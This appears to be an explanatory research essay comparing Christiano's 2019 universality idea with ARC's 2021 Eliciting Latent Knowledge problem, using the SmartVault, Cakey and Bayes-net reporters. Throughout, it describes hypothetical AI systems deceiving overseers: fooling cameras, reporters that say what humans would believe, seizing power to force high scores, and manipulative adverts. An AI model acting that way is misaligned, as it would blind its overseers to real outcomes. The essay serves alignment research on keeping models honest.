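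HumanAnswer(*q*, ω) = Answer(*q*, P(*s* | O(*s*) = ω))

P(*s* | O(*s*) = ω) is the probability of each history given the observations, and Answer turns these probabilities into a sentence. If the question is whether a cat is in the room, the sentence might be "A cat was there until recently but has probably left."

Now suppose the cat is behind the sofa, where the camera can't see it, and an AI has worked this out from evidence the person wouldn't understand. An AI that predicts the person's answer puts the camera's pictures into the formula and says that the cat has probably left. An honest AI can use the same Answer function, but it must put in probabilities that give most weight to histories with a cat behind the sofa.

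Those histories belong to the human's model of the world. The AI has its own model, which might describe the room in terms of particles or something less familiar, so it has to translate that description into the human's terms before it can use the Answer function. The formula for HumanAnswer doesn't specify how to do this.

In 2019 Christiano faced the problem of translating a description of atoms into human terms, because HCH needed a bridging hypothesis to work out which atoms were Alice. By 2021 the model that answers the questions had to learn this translation in training, but it could score well without learning it.

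*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* came out of a week's work with Christiano on one of the problems in this post. It uses a toy universe, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. It was published unfinished and now opens with a note that ARC's report has made it obsolete. The documents themselves link the honesty posts to ELK, so readers don't have to infer the connection from similar ideas.

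### Christiano's own account

In ARC's report, Christiano and colleagues trace his interest in ontology identification to a more ominous failure, in which training produces a competent agent with goals of its own. This led him to look for ways to "learn what the agent knows" instead of learning the agent itself.

An example elsewhere in the report illustrates this. Suppose the most efficient way to train a very intelligent AI, called Cakey, is to have it bake cakes and score them on how delicious they are. Once Cakey is clever enough, it seizes power and forces everyone to give its cakes top marks. Christiano hoped to obtain Cakey's knowledge without training Cakey. Imitative generalization would search for instructions that let people with AI assistants bake equally good cakes, and people could then use the same knowledge for other things.

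But the most useful instructions might be an opaque model of the world. According to the report, the difficulty is most obvious when the agent has a goal that is simple in its own model, such as making its sensors show a particular reading. People who have that model still can't use it productively or tell whether the agent's proposed actions are dangerous. From Cakey's model, they might learn exactly which actions lead to high scores, but not whether anyone would be alive and well afterwards.

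This account matches the sequence of posts. *Better priors as a safety problem* is about goal-directed systems that arise inside a learning process. *Learning the prior* proposes obtaining what such a system knows by searching for human beliefs. In later comments on that post, Christiano recognises that those beliefs may look like a network. The honesty posts address how anyone could get answers from such a network.

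The report also explains why ARC wasn't working on debate and amplification themselves. Christiano had spent some time on possible obstacles to these proposals, and he thought the most severe difficulties would arise even if the proposals worked. The report therefore assumes that they do work, and that people have AI assistants that help them do science and honestly describe the results, as far as their abilities and resources allow.

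The link to universality is much less direct. A footnote to this explanation lists nine examples of work on these obstacles by Christiano and others, including *Universality and consequentialism within HCH*, informed oversight, debate, and obfuscated arguments. So Christiano counted at least part of the universality work among the investigations that led him to ELK. The footnote contains no claim that he had answered the question of universality, and no explanation of why he stopped working on it.

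The report also assumes that AI assistants are honest and helpful. This is weaker than universality, because it doesn't guarantee that people who use the assistants will know everything the predicting model knows. If an overseer were universal with respect to a model that knew someone had tampered with a camera, the overseer would know about the tampering too, and no one would need to make the model report it. Christiano's reason for moving on therefore depends on the possibility that amplification keeps its assistants honest but still leaves the overseer knowing less than the model.

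## Why does the 2021 report say that better-informed overseers are not enough?

Christiano and colleagues argue for this possibility with the SmartVault, an imaginary building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many devices for detecting and stopping robbers. The owners don't know how to operate all the devices, so they leave that to an AI.

The AI works like Christiano's unaligned benchmark. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and a search picks the actions whose forecast video should get the best score from people. The owners only have to recognise a video that shows the diamond still on its pedestal, so they don't have to understand the actions.

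The search may therefore choose actions that replace the diamond with a convincing fake or make the camera show a false picture. The owners could add more cameras or send someone to look. But Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, where the AI incapacitates that person and writes their report. They also think it would be dangerous to depend on a contest in which the owners keep adding sensors and the AI keeps looking for ways to fool them.

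The predictor has the information that would expose the trick. If a robber is going to feed the camera a false picture, the predictor can only forecast the video correctly by taking the false picture into account. An honest "no" to the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" would be enough for the owners to reject the plan, even if they didn't understand how the robber faked the picture.

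### Two reporters with the same score

To get such answers, engineers could add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions. They would train it on scenes in which a weak AI operates the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens. The weak AI might tamper with the camera, but only in ways that anyone would notice. The engineers would hope the reporter also answers honestly when a stronger AI does something people can't follow.

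Christiano and colleagues test this hope on a simple case in which the predictor and the humans both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables, or nodes, with an arrow from one node to another if the second depends on the first. Given the values of some nodes, one can use the net to calculate how probable each value of the other nodes is. Christiano and colleagues don't expect a real neural network to reason so neatly, but they see no reason why an honest reporter should be impossible in this case, and they doubt that a messier predictor would make honesty easier to train.

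Suppose the predictor has a node for each position in space, which gives what is at that position. The humans have a node for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". Two reporters could connect these nets:

- **The direct translator** looks through the predictor's positions, finds the diamond, and checks which of the human values fits that position. It then answers the question from the human node.
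- **The human simulator** takes only the video and the actions from the predictor. It works out what a person who saw them would believe, and answers with that.

A few invented scenes show why training can't distinguish them:

| Scene | Used in training? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries the diamond past the camera | Yes | No | No |
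| A robber takes the diamond and tapes a crooked photograph of it over the lens | Yes | No | No |
| A robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake without the camera showing it | No | No | Yes |

People can label the first three scenes correctly, and both reporters match those labels, so both get the same training score. The fourth scene would separate them, but people who had only the video and the actions would label it "yes". If such a scene got into the training data, its wrong label would favour the human simulator. The report mostly sets this danger aside by assuming that the labels contain no errors, which makes the problem easier.

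Even with perfect labels, nobody knows which of the two reporters training would find. If it finds the human simulator, the search can again get a good score by fooling the owners.

The report then proceeds as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method, and the breaker describes a plausible situation in which the method produces a bad reporter. The builder can try to show that the situation is inconsistent or implausible, and otherwise has to propose a better method. The obvious improvement is to get labels from people who know more than the camera shows, and the builder tries three ways to do this.

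### The person who made the plan

In the first attempt, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the scene. Since the operator chose the actions in order to tamper with the camera, the label can be right even when every observer is wrong.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives an example in which the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a human could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and bases the plan on flaw 9. An observer thinks of flaws 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign that anyone has used them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. If the observer is equally likely to think of any of the flaws, there is only a 3% chance that the right one is among the three. A reporter that simulates this observer will therefore get most such scenes wrong, while the direct translator reports the tampering whenever the predictor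 has recognised it.

The breaker replies with a better simulator. The operator's plan isn't beyond the observer's understanding, since the observer would follow it at once if the operator explained it. So a reporter could use the same human Bayes net but search it more thoroughly, checking for all one hundred flaws where a person would check for three. There are then two possibilities for each of the operator's plans:

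1. The predictor recognises that the plan uses flaw 9, which is how it knows that the video will look normal. The better simulator can recognise this too, so both reporters give the right answer.
2. The predictor misses the flaw. The direct translator has no knowledge of the tampering to translate, so both reporters give the wrong answer.

The direct translator has no advantage in either case. Much harder puzzles don't obviously help. For example, an operator could write and encrypt a text that an observer might need an exponentially long time to decrypt. But the predictor can't decrypt it either, so both reporters could fail to answer the question.

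The two reporters differ once the AI uses knowledge that is missing from the human Bayes net. In the report's example, the AI exploits a fact about transistors that lets it corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. The better simulator checks all one hundred flaws, finds nothing, and reports that the diamond is safe, while the direct translator reports that it is gone.

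A reporter that learned to give the operator's answers could still fail to reveal the purpose of this attack. An operator would know what their own plan was for, but no human operator could have planned this one. The reporter may therefore simulate someone who chose these actions by accident and is as surprised by the result as the observer. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" concedes that such an accident is not really the most likely explanation of the scene, but still considers this a very plausible way for the reporter to generalise, because training never showed it anything so improbable.

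### Assistants that do science

The second attempt is to teach people about the transistors. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean everything people do to understand the world better, including reading books, considering arguments and running experiments. AI assistants could do much of this work and explain the results. Engineers would train the assistants by debate, amplification or recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI systems they have already trained to help them judge the next ones.

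Once the assistants have explained the fact about transistors, a human operator can plan an attack that uses it and label the scene correctly. A reporter that relies on the original human Bayes net will get this scene wrong no matter how thoroughly it searches, so the correctly labeled scene defeats the previous counterexample.

The new counterexample assumes that debate and amplification work, so the only difficulty is how much honest assistants can find out with a given amount of effort. The predictor learned by gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, which repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers to improve its predictions. Nobody has to understand those adjustments, whereas people and their assistants change their picture of the world in steps that people can follow. According to the report, there is no particular reason to expect these two processes to acquire the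 same knowledge for the same effort.

The 2021 report gives the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A more powerful AlphaFold would only have to predict the shape, and training a model that can also explain why a protein folds that way might cost much more. The report describes a possible future in which the best way to understand biology is to train large networks that predict it well, even if people know nothing about these networks except that their predictions are good.

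The difference in computation matters because training a safe vault must take only slightly more computation than training an unsafe one. Suppose training the SmartVault AI takes 100 units of computation, its owners will accept 110 for a safe version, and assistants would need 1,000 to teach people everything the predictor has learned. With the 10 extra units, the assistants may explain the transistors but leave out much else. A bad reporter can then simulate the best-informed humans that 10 units can produce. It agrees with every label those humans can give, but fails when the AI uses something they never had time to learn.

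The humans in this scenario could eventually learn the missing facts. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for solutions in early 2022, defines the human Bayes net as everything people understand after the assistants have spent their limited budget, and expects that people would learn the rest with more time or assistance. The counterexample therefore doesn't depend on the possibility, which Christiano had raised in 2019, that some facts are permanently beyond human understanding.

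Christiano and colleagues call the counterexample plausible. In a footnote, they add that it looks so at least superficially, and they invite a rebuttal. A builder might undermine the counterexample by showing that groups of humans doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can learn, but they didn't see how a builder would do this. Whenever the builder suggests a way for people to discover some feature of the world, the breaker can answer that it wouldn't work, and the builder would have to find a contradiction in those answers.

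This puts the burden of proof on the builder. Under the report's rules, a plausible scenario is enough to reject a method, but it is weak evidence about whether human science would fall so far behind. The report offers the AlphaFold comparison as an intuition and does not measure how the resources needed in the two cases differ.

The scenario also assumes that universality fails in practice, because an overseer that knew everything the predictor knows, using only slightly more computation, would defeat the counterexample. The report doesn't discuss the scenario in terms of universality, and it doesn't prove that such an overseer can't exist.

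### The best model may not contain a diamond

If gradient descent finds knowledge more efficiently than science does, people could use it to improve their own picture of the world. The third attempt does this through imitative generalization, with changes to the human Bayes net in place of the notes. People adopt the net that lets them predict the videos best, then use it to operate the vault and label the results. At best, they get the most accurate picture that the available computation can find, including anything science would be too slow to discover.

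This would defeat the reporter that simulates humans who have a limited budget for science. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes the method as even more speculative than debate and amplification, but again assumes it works as well as it could.

The breaker now questions what people can do with the net they receive. The builder hopes that the net will add the behaviour of transistors and leave familiar nodes such as "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But the search selects for good predictions, and the net that predicts best may have no such nodes. Or it may keep a node called "diamond" but change what the node stands for, which could be worse if nobody notices.

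People's preference for plausible changes doesn't rule out a net without diamonds, because enough data can outweigh it, as with the photographs of birds.

A person who adopts such a net could predict what every part of the camera picture will look like in an hour, but not whether the diamond will be there, because they can't tell from the net which nodes have to do with diamonds. They are therefore no better at labelling the scenes where the two reporters give different answers.

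The 2021 report argues that this doesn't make the problem hopeless, because understanding a model may be much easier than discovering it. In its example, aliens who are simulating our universe give us the program, a computer to run it on, and software that turns the result into a video. Working out the program's rules ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the program running, we could watch ourselves walk and talk in the video while we looked for the corresponding parts of the simulation. We might find the right correspondence in only a few years, and it might be obvious that it was right once we had it.

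If people could recognise the right correspondence, engineers might be able to turn their test for it into a training score for the reporter. But the report asks for a description of how people would recognise it for any Bayes net the breaker might propose, not just the hope that they would know it when they saw it. No one would have to follow the procedure, but it would have to be clear that a team of humans, or a tree of humans with assistants, could carry it out given enough time.

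Without that description, the problem is much the same as at the start. People have a model that makes excellent predictions and want to ask it about diamonds. They can label the scenes they understand and search for a reporter that agrees with the labels, but they may get the human simulator. Christiano's hypothetical overseer of 2019 had a similar problem when it had a list of atoms and needed to find Alice.

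### What is left to identify

Christiano and colleagues call the remaining case ontology identification. An ontology is the set of concepts that a model uses to describe the world. In this case, the predictor reasons with a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human's model, and the main challenge is to find the correspondence. ELK is the broader problem, since a predictor might work quite differently.

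They describe several ways in which the two sets of concepts might differ:

- The AI might describe the world at a lower level. People think of solid objects and liquids, for example, while the AI thinks only of atoms.
- The AI might describe the world at a higher level. It could forecast the distant future from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through a society, without ever representing what any individual believes or wants.
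- The AI's concepts might be neither higher nor lower than ours. It might mix rules of thumb about how to reason with beliefs about particular things, or follow a tangle of correlations that has no levels at all.

The first kind of difference is the easiest to picture and may be the easiest to handle, though the report doesn't consider it very likely. Human science is unusually good at tracking how new concepts account for old ones. A chemist who learns about carbon atoms also learns how they make up a diamond. So if the predictor's advantage over people were a better theory of matter, human science might keep up with gradient descent, and a suitable training method might find the translation fairly easily.

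The 2021 report treats the third kind as the most worrying. It notes that researchers recognised some of the structures inside the large language models of the time but could not recognise many others. The models might still have worked mainly with human concepts that nobody had located yet, or some of their reasoning might have had no short explanation. In the second case, it is hard to tell whether a model's words express its own beliefs or predict what a person would say.

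"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives no precise definition of a correct translation. It offers the intuition that both Bayes nets predict well because each corresponds to reality in some way. The right translation would go from the predictor's net to reality, and from there to the human net, but nobody can write down the middle step. The report argues that this needn't hold up the research, because it is clear what an honest reporter should say in its counterexamples. If the diamond is in another country, the right answer is "no" on any sensible account of the translation.

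Ontology identification also leaves out predictors that do some learning of their own. A predictor might, for example, train a small model of the objects in the vault to forecast their movements faster. That inner model would have its own latent knowledge and would need its own reporter. The outer reporter might train one, but the inner reporter might then say what people would believe, since that also scores well. The report defers this case until the simpler one is solved, and expresses great uncertainty about whether ontology identification makes up 50% or only 5% of the remaining difficulty.

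### Why a simpler reporter may be dishonest

After three attempts to improve the data, the Alignment Research Center suspected that no data would be enough. Training would probably have to depend on how the reporter works as well as on what it answers. Engineers could do this with a regulariser, a penalty they add to the training score so that training selects some reporters over others that answer equally well.

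The simplest regulariser penalises complexity, and there is a good argument that this would favour the direct translator. The human simulator needs a description of the whole human Bayes net, including how every concept relates to the others. The direct translator needs only something like a dictionary for finding each human concept in the predictor's net, which seems shorter. If the reporter answered only one kind of question, such as where the diamonds are, the dictionary would be even shorter, but the simulator would still need the whole human net.

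The breaker replies by making the predictor bigger. The simulator stays the same length, because its length depends only on the human net, but the translator's length depends on how much it takes to describe a human concept in the predictor's terms, which has no obvious upper limit. Christiano and colleagues give the example of counting the people in a room. If the predictor describes the room as solid bodies, the translator needs a rule for recognising people among them. That rule may get longer each time the predictor moves to a finer description, such as molecules, atoms or fields, while the simulator still only has to model a person watching the video.

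The report uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, to make the comparison more exact. The predictor tracks every cell, while people see only how many cells are on in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. People explain these counts with a few kinds of object that follow simple rules. One kind has a size of five and moves diagonally, and another alternates between sizes of six and eight. The human simulator has to contain these rules, while the direct translator has to contain the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object.

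When the objects are small, the patterns are short. If the objects consist of many thousands of cells, the translator has to store every cell, but a habit such as "moves diagonally" takes about as many words as before. Suppose the human model takes 10,000 bits, there are ten kinds of object, and the translator needs one bit for each cell in a pattern:

| Cells in each object | Translator for all ten kinds, in bits | Translator for one kind, in bits | Human simulator, in bits |
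|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

A penalty on complexity selects the honest reporter when objects are small, but the human simulator when they have more than 1,000 cells. Asking about only one kind of object raises the limit to 10,000 cells but doesn't remove it. These numbers are invented and assume a human model of fixed size. In the report's analysis, the human model may grow with the objects, but more slowly than the patterns do.

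The report concedes that the room example isn't very realistic and that nobody could keep adding levels forever, because the physical world has only finite complexity. But the translator only has to be longer than the simulator for the problem to arise, and the report says it is plausible that translation was already quite complex for the neural networks of 2021.

The same difference in complexity also caused some of the methods submitted to the contest to fail. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one family of proposals that started from two scenes with identical videos. In one scene the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. The human simulator answers "yes" in both, while the direct translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second. Training might therefore reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's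 internal state.

But a bad reporter can produce this variation without translating anything. It can use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that a person would find consistent with the video. Its answers may then differ between the two scenes, but the difference has nothing to do with where the diamond is. When simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating, so is this trick.

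## Which assumptions were dropped and which were kept?

The table compares what Christiano assumed about universality in 2019 with what he and his colleagues at ARC assumed about ELK in 2021.

| | Universality (2019) | ELK (2021) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must know the answer | The overseer | The model, whose reporter gives the answer | Dropped |
| Which beliefs count | Every belief one can reasonably ascribe | Answers to narrow, unambiguous questions | Weakened |
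| Which systems count | Any computation C | Any model trained by gradient descent | Weakened |
| When a method succeeds | An observer always adopts the overseer's beliefs | Nobody can find a clear counterexample | Weakened |
| Goal-directed processes inside HCH | A danger to filter out | Assumed away for the sake of argument | Set aside |
| Cost | Slightly above that of C | Slightly above that of the unaligned benchmark | Kept |
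| How the system reasons | In any way at all | In any way that training produces | Kept |
| Formal definition of knowledge | None | None | Kept |
| Amplified humans | Serve as the overseer | Use the reporter's answers to judge outcomes | Kept, in a new role |

### The answer comes from the model

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues state ELK more formally. They start with an ordinary training setup, with a model architecture, a loss function (the score that training is meant to lower) and an optimisation algorithm. A solution must include a modified architecture that can answer a question in ordinary language after producing its usual outputs, and a modified training procedure that uses a similar amount of computation. The resulting model must run about as fast as the ordinary one and get a similar loss when it isn't asked a question. When it is asked one, it must never give an answer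 that it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another.

This statement doesn't mention an overseer. Under universality, the SmartVault's owners would need an overseer that knew the diamond was gone, whatever the model told them.

ELK removes a very demanding requirement, but unlike universality, it makes safety depend on the model's honesty. Even if the fiction machine's answers were all dishonest, a universal overseer would still score its story correctly.

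Hubinger read universality as a formal account of transparency or honesty, which brings the two aims closer together. Applied to the SmartVault's predictor, his version of the definition would require the predictor to report all its latent knowledge. ELK requires less because it limits the questions the predictor has to answer.

### Only questions with plain answers

ARC's problem covers what Christiano and colleagues call narrow elicitation. The question must already mean something to the person who asks it, and the right answer must be unambiguous to anyone who understands what happened. The model doesn't have to explain new concepts or settle borderline cases. If something important happens that people have no way to ask about, the model may leave it out.

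The main question is why things look normal on camera. If a video shows a contented person at home, the ordinary explanation is that the person is there and content, and that the camera works. But someone might have pointed the camera at a film, built an automaton or trained an actor. Each of these takes deliberate effort to make the picture look right, and an honest reporter has to distinguish them from the ordinary explanation, though it doesn't have to describe the trick. Even "it just happened by chance" would be acceptable, because it tells people that the ordinary explanation is false.

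ARC uses a chair to restate the ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same one after its owners have replaced every plank. Suppose someone asks an AI whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago. The AI may think only in terms of fields that change constantly, but it should still say yes, because "the same chair" is how the person explains why the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05. If someone had swapped it for a lookalike in between, or replaced it one tiny piece at a time, it would be unambiguously wrong to say that nothing had happened to it. In the piece-by-piece case, people could argue about whether it was the same chair, but the reporter only has to avoid giving a false reason for the chair's appearance.

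Sometimes the human concept is mistaken. For example, people might think flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while their AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, ARC would intuitively like the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people call miasma. If a terrorist had instead used the guest list to poison all ten, the AI should not say this, because the poisoning only happens to produce the same pattern. But ARC does not require the AI to explain viruses to people, and it would not reject a training method over a wrong answer about miasma, because the concept isn't rich enough to support unambiguous statements.

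If the AI knows that a virus spread through the party, a universal overseer must reflect this in its stated beliefs as far as its language allows. English can express a great deal if compound terms can be any length. An overseer that reasoned only about miasma would not dominate the AI, because an observer who learned what the AI believed, and how well it had predicted past outbreaks, would revise the overseer's estimate of who was likely to fall ill next.

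Another example shows how much ELK lets the AI leave out. Bob has tiny machines in his brain, and when Alice asks him for a random number between 1 and 10, the machines make him say 7. The AI may attribute this to randomness, because nobody expects a better explanation of a random choice. But if Alice asks for the capital of France and a machine makes him say "Paris", the AI can't claim that he said it because he learned it in school. People do explain Bob's knowledge of Paris that way, and in this case the explanation is false.

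Christiano and colleagues thought there was a good chance that narrow answers would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. They reasoned that if AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves, and that if it becomes debatable whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong.

### How can anyone tell that a model knew?

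Christiano had no definition of knowledge in 2019, so he let every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs count. In 2021 Christiano and colleagues still had no definition, but they listed seven informal signs that a model knew its answer was the worse of two. If a breaker can describe a case that clearly shows all seven, this is compelling evidence that the training method is inadequate. Suppose the model says that the diamond is in the vault when it isn't. The signs are then roughly these:

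- The question is plainly about something in the real world, and it was equally plain in the relevant training examples.
- The two answers are very different.
- The diamond's location has observable effects, and people roughly understand them.
- The model understands how people use words like "diamond", and would answer correctly in cases where people could tell the answer and training rewarded it.
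- The diamond's location matters to the loss, because the best prediction depends on it.
- Some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the diamond, and the model gets a lower loss because of this.
- In this particular case, the same feature makes the model's prediction fit the real world, where the diamond is gone, much better than it would fit a world where the diamond was still there.

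The signs about the question and its wording have no counterpart in universality, which also covers beliefs that nobody has asked about. The signs about the model's computation resemble Christiano's 2019 test of how a program's output depends on the facts. That test was awkward to apply to prime numbers because they could not have been composite. ELK avoids some of the most troublesome counterfactuals by limiting its questions to the outside world, where a diamond, for example, could have been somewhere else.

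The last sign can still be hard to apply. Suppose a robber hides the theft from the camera with a picture, and the video is identical to one with the diamond in place. The model's prediction then fits both situations equally well, so the sign is missing. The sign is present if the question is whether someone tampered with the camera's view. Without the picture, the camera would have shown an empty pedestal, so the model predicted correctly only because it took the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues don't treat the signs as necessary conditions, so a breaker could still argue that the model knew about the theft, but people would have to judge that argument. ARC accepted this reliance on human judgement because every method it had considered failed in cases where nobody seriously doubted what the model knew.

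*Two challenges for ELK* raises problems with distinguishing a model's beliefs from its other representations. For example, a predictor might represent the diamond as safe because that is what a guard believes. This representation also helps it predict the video, since the guard acts on his beliefs. ARC's requirement that a feature reliably track the diamond helps somewhat, because this feature would follow the guard's opinion even when he was wrong. But to discover that, someone would need cases where the guard was wrong and they already knew where the diamond was.

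It is also unclear what it means for a predictor's beliefs to be true, since its training rewards only correct predictions of what it will observe. *ELK Thought Dump* calls a theory of truth based on such predictions "solipsistic", because it cannot account for the truth of statements about people or objects outside the observer. Each agent would develop a private language for its own observations and could not communicate with other agents. ARC avoids this problem in its signs by assuming from the start that the question refers to something in the outside world that both the model and the human can track.

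*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem formally without settling what knowledge is. It represents an agent's beliefs as a causal model, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Each question is about the value of one named variable. A variable is latent for someone who can't observe it directly. Friedl and colleagues point out that the original account of ELK doesn't specify whose latent variables it means, and they choose those of the person asking.

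In one of Friedl and colleagues' examples, a drone sends the same camera and laser readings to its own AI and to a person. The person can't interpret the laser readings, so the AI has much better estimates of the shape and distance of nearby objects. When Christiano defined universality, he was most interested in situations like this, where both parties have the same data. But he also wanted to compare what different reasoners can work out from that data. Friedl and colleagues instead assume that every agent makes the best possible use of its model of the world, so differences in computing power play no part in their version.

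### Which systems does each problem cover?

Universality applies to any computation, while ELK applies to models trained by gradient descent. Christiano and colleagues at ARC use predictors as their examples, but they say the problem statement carries over almost word for word to other models trained this way, including agents that learn directly from reward.

Christiano had already considered a restriction similar to ELK's in 2019. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he thought it quite possible that the definition should focus on computations that search for a program that works, as neural network training does, and then apply it to new cases. He kept the broader definition partly to cover memetic selection in large groups of people, and partly because he didn't see how the restriction would simplify it.

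Among trained models, ELK covers as wide a range of ways of reasoning as universality does. The Bayes net is only a test case, and ARC looked at several others. An earlier version of its report covered a system that makes logical deductions, which Christiano had also used as his simplest case in 2019. Christiano and colleagues expected each deduction to behave much like a step of calculation in a Bayes net, so that a direct translator could still put the results into human terms.

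Systems that build other systems are harder to cover. A predictor might have the equivalent of pen and paper, and use an inner model to decide what to do with them. Knowledge could then arise both in the inner model and in any program it runs on paper, and each would need a reporter. The program might be a new kind of AI unlike anything in machine learning. ARC left that possibility to future people and AI systems, and hoped to put them in a good position to deal with it.

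In 2019 Christiano could hope that an overseer would understand such a program by learning its designer's reasons. ELK has no such overseer, so training must somehow ensure that any program the predictor builds also answers questions honestly.

### When has a method succeeded?

The 2019 test, dominance, and the 2021 test, the search for a counterexample, both depend on judgments that can be wrong. The first relies on an observer's judgment that an overseer can be trusted, and the second on researchers' judgment about whether a model knew better.

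Someone trying to establish universality would have to consider every quantity and every reasonable ascription, whereas a breaker can reject a method for ELK with a single case, and can choose one where the model's knowledge is obvious. This is how ARC could reject so many methods without a definition of knowledge.

Success is harder to recognise, because a breaker may run out of counterexamples for lack of imagination even when the method is unsound. If a method survived on paper, Christiano and colleagues would consider it ready to test in practice. They would also count it as significant progress if a method's only apparent failures were debatable.

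### How much extra computation?

Both problems require safety with little overhead. With Christiano's constant multiple *k*, this overhead grows in proportion to the system, while ARC would ideally like it to grow more slowly than the benchmark.

With a *k* of 1.1, the overhead is always 10%, which is 10 units for a benchmark of 100 and 1,000 units for a benchmark of 10,000. If the overhead instead grows with the square root of the benchmark, it is still 10 units at 100, but only 100 units, or 1%, at 10,000. The relative overhead of safety would then shrink as systems grew.

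Using little compute to train a reporter also matters when a predictor trains small models of its own. If it trains a new model for every scene, each model can have its own reporter only if training the reporter takes little more compute than training the model.

### What amplified humans still do

ARC did not solve the problem of goal-directed processes inside HCH, which Christiano had hoped to handle with a filter. Assuming honest assistants let Christiano and colleagues study ELK separately, but they concede there may be no viable way to train such assistants safely. Anyone carrying out their whole plan would still have to deal with the problem, because the plan relies heavily on amplified humans.

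They are meant partly to keep mistakes that would favour a human simulator out of the training labels. AI critics could point out how a judgement could be wrong, so that people label only the cases they are sure about. ARC discussed error rates as low as one in a billion. A sophisticated critic might make people doubt anything, and Christiano and his co-authors hoped that amplification or debate would protect against this.

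Amplified humans still have a role once the reporter works. In the plan for Cakey, the cake-baking AI, ELK translates the world model most useful for baking into concepts such as people being alive. An amplified human then uses the model and its translation to score predicted futures, and engineers train a new AI on the scores.

Narrow elicitation makes it difficult to score actions. In informed oversight, a universal overseer used its own estimate of each action's value as the reward. A narrow reporter can't give that estimate, because "How good are the consequences of this action?" is far outside its scope.

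Christiano and colleagues propose to get around this with indirect normativity, which defines good outcomes through a process for deciding what is good. A person considers possible versions of themselves from the next day and picks the one they would most like to make decisions for them. For example, they would probably choose a version who had eaten over one who had missed a meal. A narrow reporter can supply facts like these. The chosen person then picks a successor in the same way, and this continues for a long time, ideally with wiser and wiser people. The AI takes the action it predicts the last person chosen would like best.

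People could have help at each step. Two AI systems might debate which successor to choose and justify their predictions by asking the reporter questions. The debate would help people weigh the facts that the reporter supplied.

This process could still fail if manipulation is too subtle for a narrow reporter to mention. In ARC's example, someone watches a ten-second advert and five years later decides to devote their life to making paperclips. A brilliant marketer chose the advert to cause this, but nothing in between looked wrong. The proposed defence is to compare many futures that seemed equally good beforehand. If the person could have watched any of 1,000 adverts, and 999 of the resulting people don't care about paperclips, the remaining one shouldn't decide what is good.

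An average can also mislead. If most mixtures of gases slowly drove people mad without obvious symptoms, most of the futures in the comparison would contain mad people, and the sane people who breathed ordinary air would be the exception. Christiano and colleagues would therefore also favour the conditions to which people are adapted. They were far from certain that the whole defence would work, but they did not want to reject an approach to ELK just because it can't detect subtle manipulation.

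If the AI knew what the advert would do, a universal overseer would know too, so people wouldn't have to infer the manipulation from an average. ARC made the reporter's task easier by asking only narrow questions, but this left more work for whoever uses the reporter's answers.

### Would solving one problem solve the other?

Christiano and colleagues don't discuss whether a universal overseer would also solve ELK, so any answer is an inference from the definitions.

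Suppose the SmartVault's owners have an overseer that is universal with respect to the predictor and takes little more compute to run. Suppose also that the predictor shows all the signs of knowing that someone has taken the diamond. If some reasonable ascription procedure ascribes that knowledge to the predictor on the basis of those signs, the overseer's beliefs have to take the theft into account, and the owners can learn about it by asking the overseer.

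ELK also requires a trained model that answers quickly. Engineers could train one to imitate the overseer. If the overseer knew everything the predictor knows, a simulator would be fine, because a good simulation of the overseer would give the right answer. A human simulator is dangerous because the humans it simulates know less than the predictor.

This works only if the overseer uses little enough compute and the imitation stays accurate in new scenes. An overseer that uses twice as much compute as the predictor could still count as universal in the 2019 sense, but it would exceed ARC's limit.

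Dominance is a claim about what an observer should expect, so it allows the overseer to be unlucky now and then, whereas ARC rejects a method for a single plausible failure. This difference is smaller than it seems, because dominance has to hold whatever simple fact the observer learns about the overseer's and predictor's beliefs. If a breaker can use such a fact to describe a kind of case where the observer would expect the overseer to be wrong, the overseer doesn't dominate the predictor.

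A narrow reporter, on the other hand, doesn't make an overseer universal. It can attribute flu to miasma, attribute Bob's 7 to chance and leave out the advert, and still meet ARC's requirements. If the predictor knew better about any of these, a universal overseer would have to know better too.

So far universality seems to be the harder problem, but its definition requires that an ascription procedure not do the "hard work" itself, and ELK has no such condition. Christiano and colleagues say that ELK is hardest when a human concept is a very complicated function of the model's internal workings, especially when identifying the concept is more complex than describing the original predictor. A solution to ELK has to answer correctly even then, but a universal overseer may not have to, depending on whether such a long translation from the model's workings to the human concept counts as "hard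 work".

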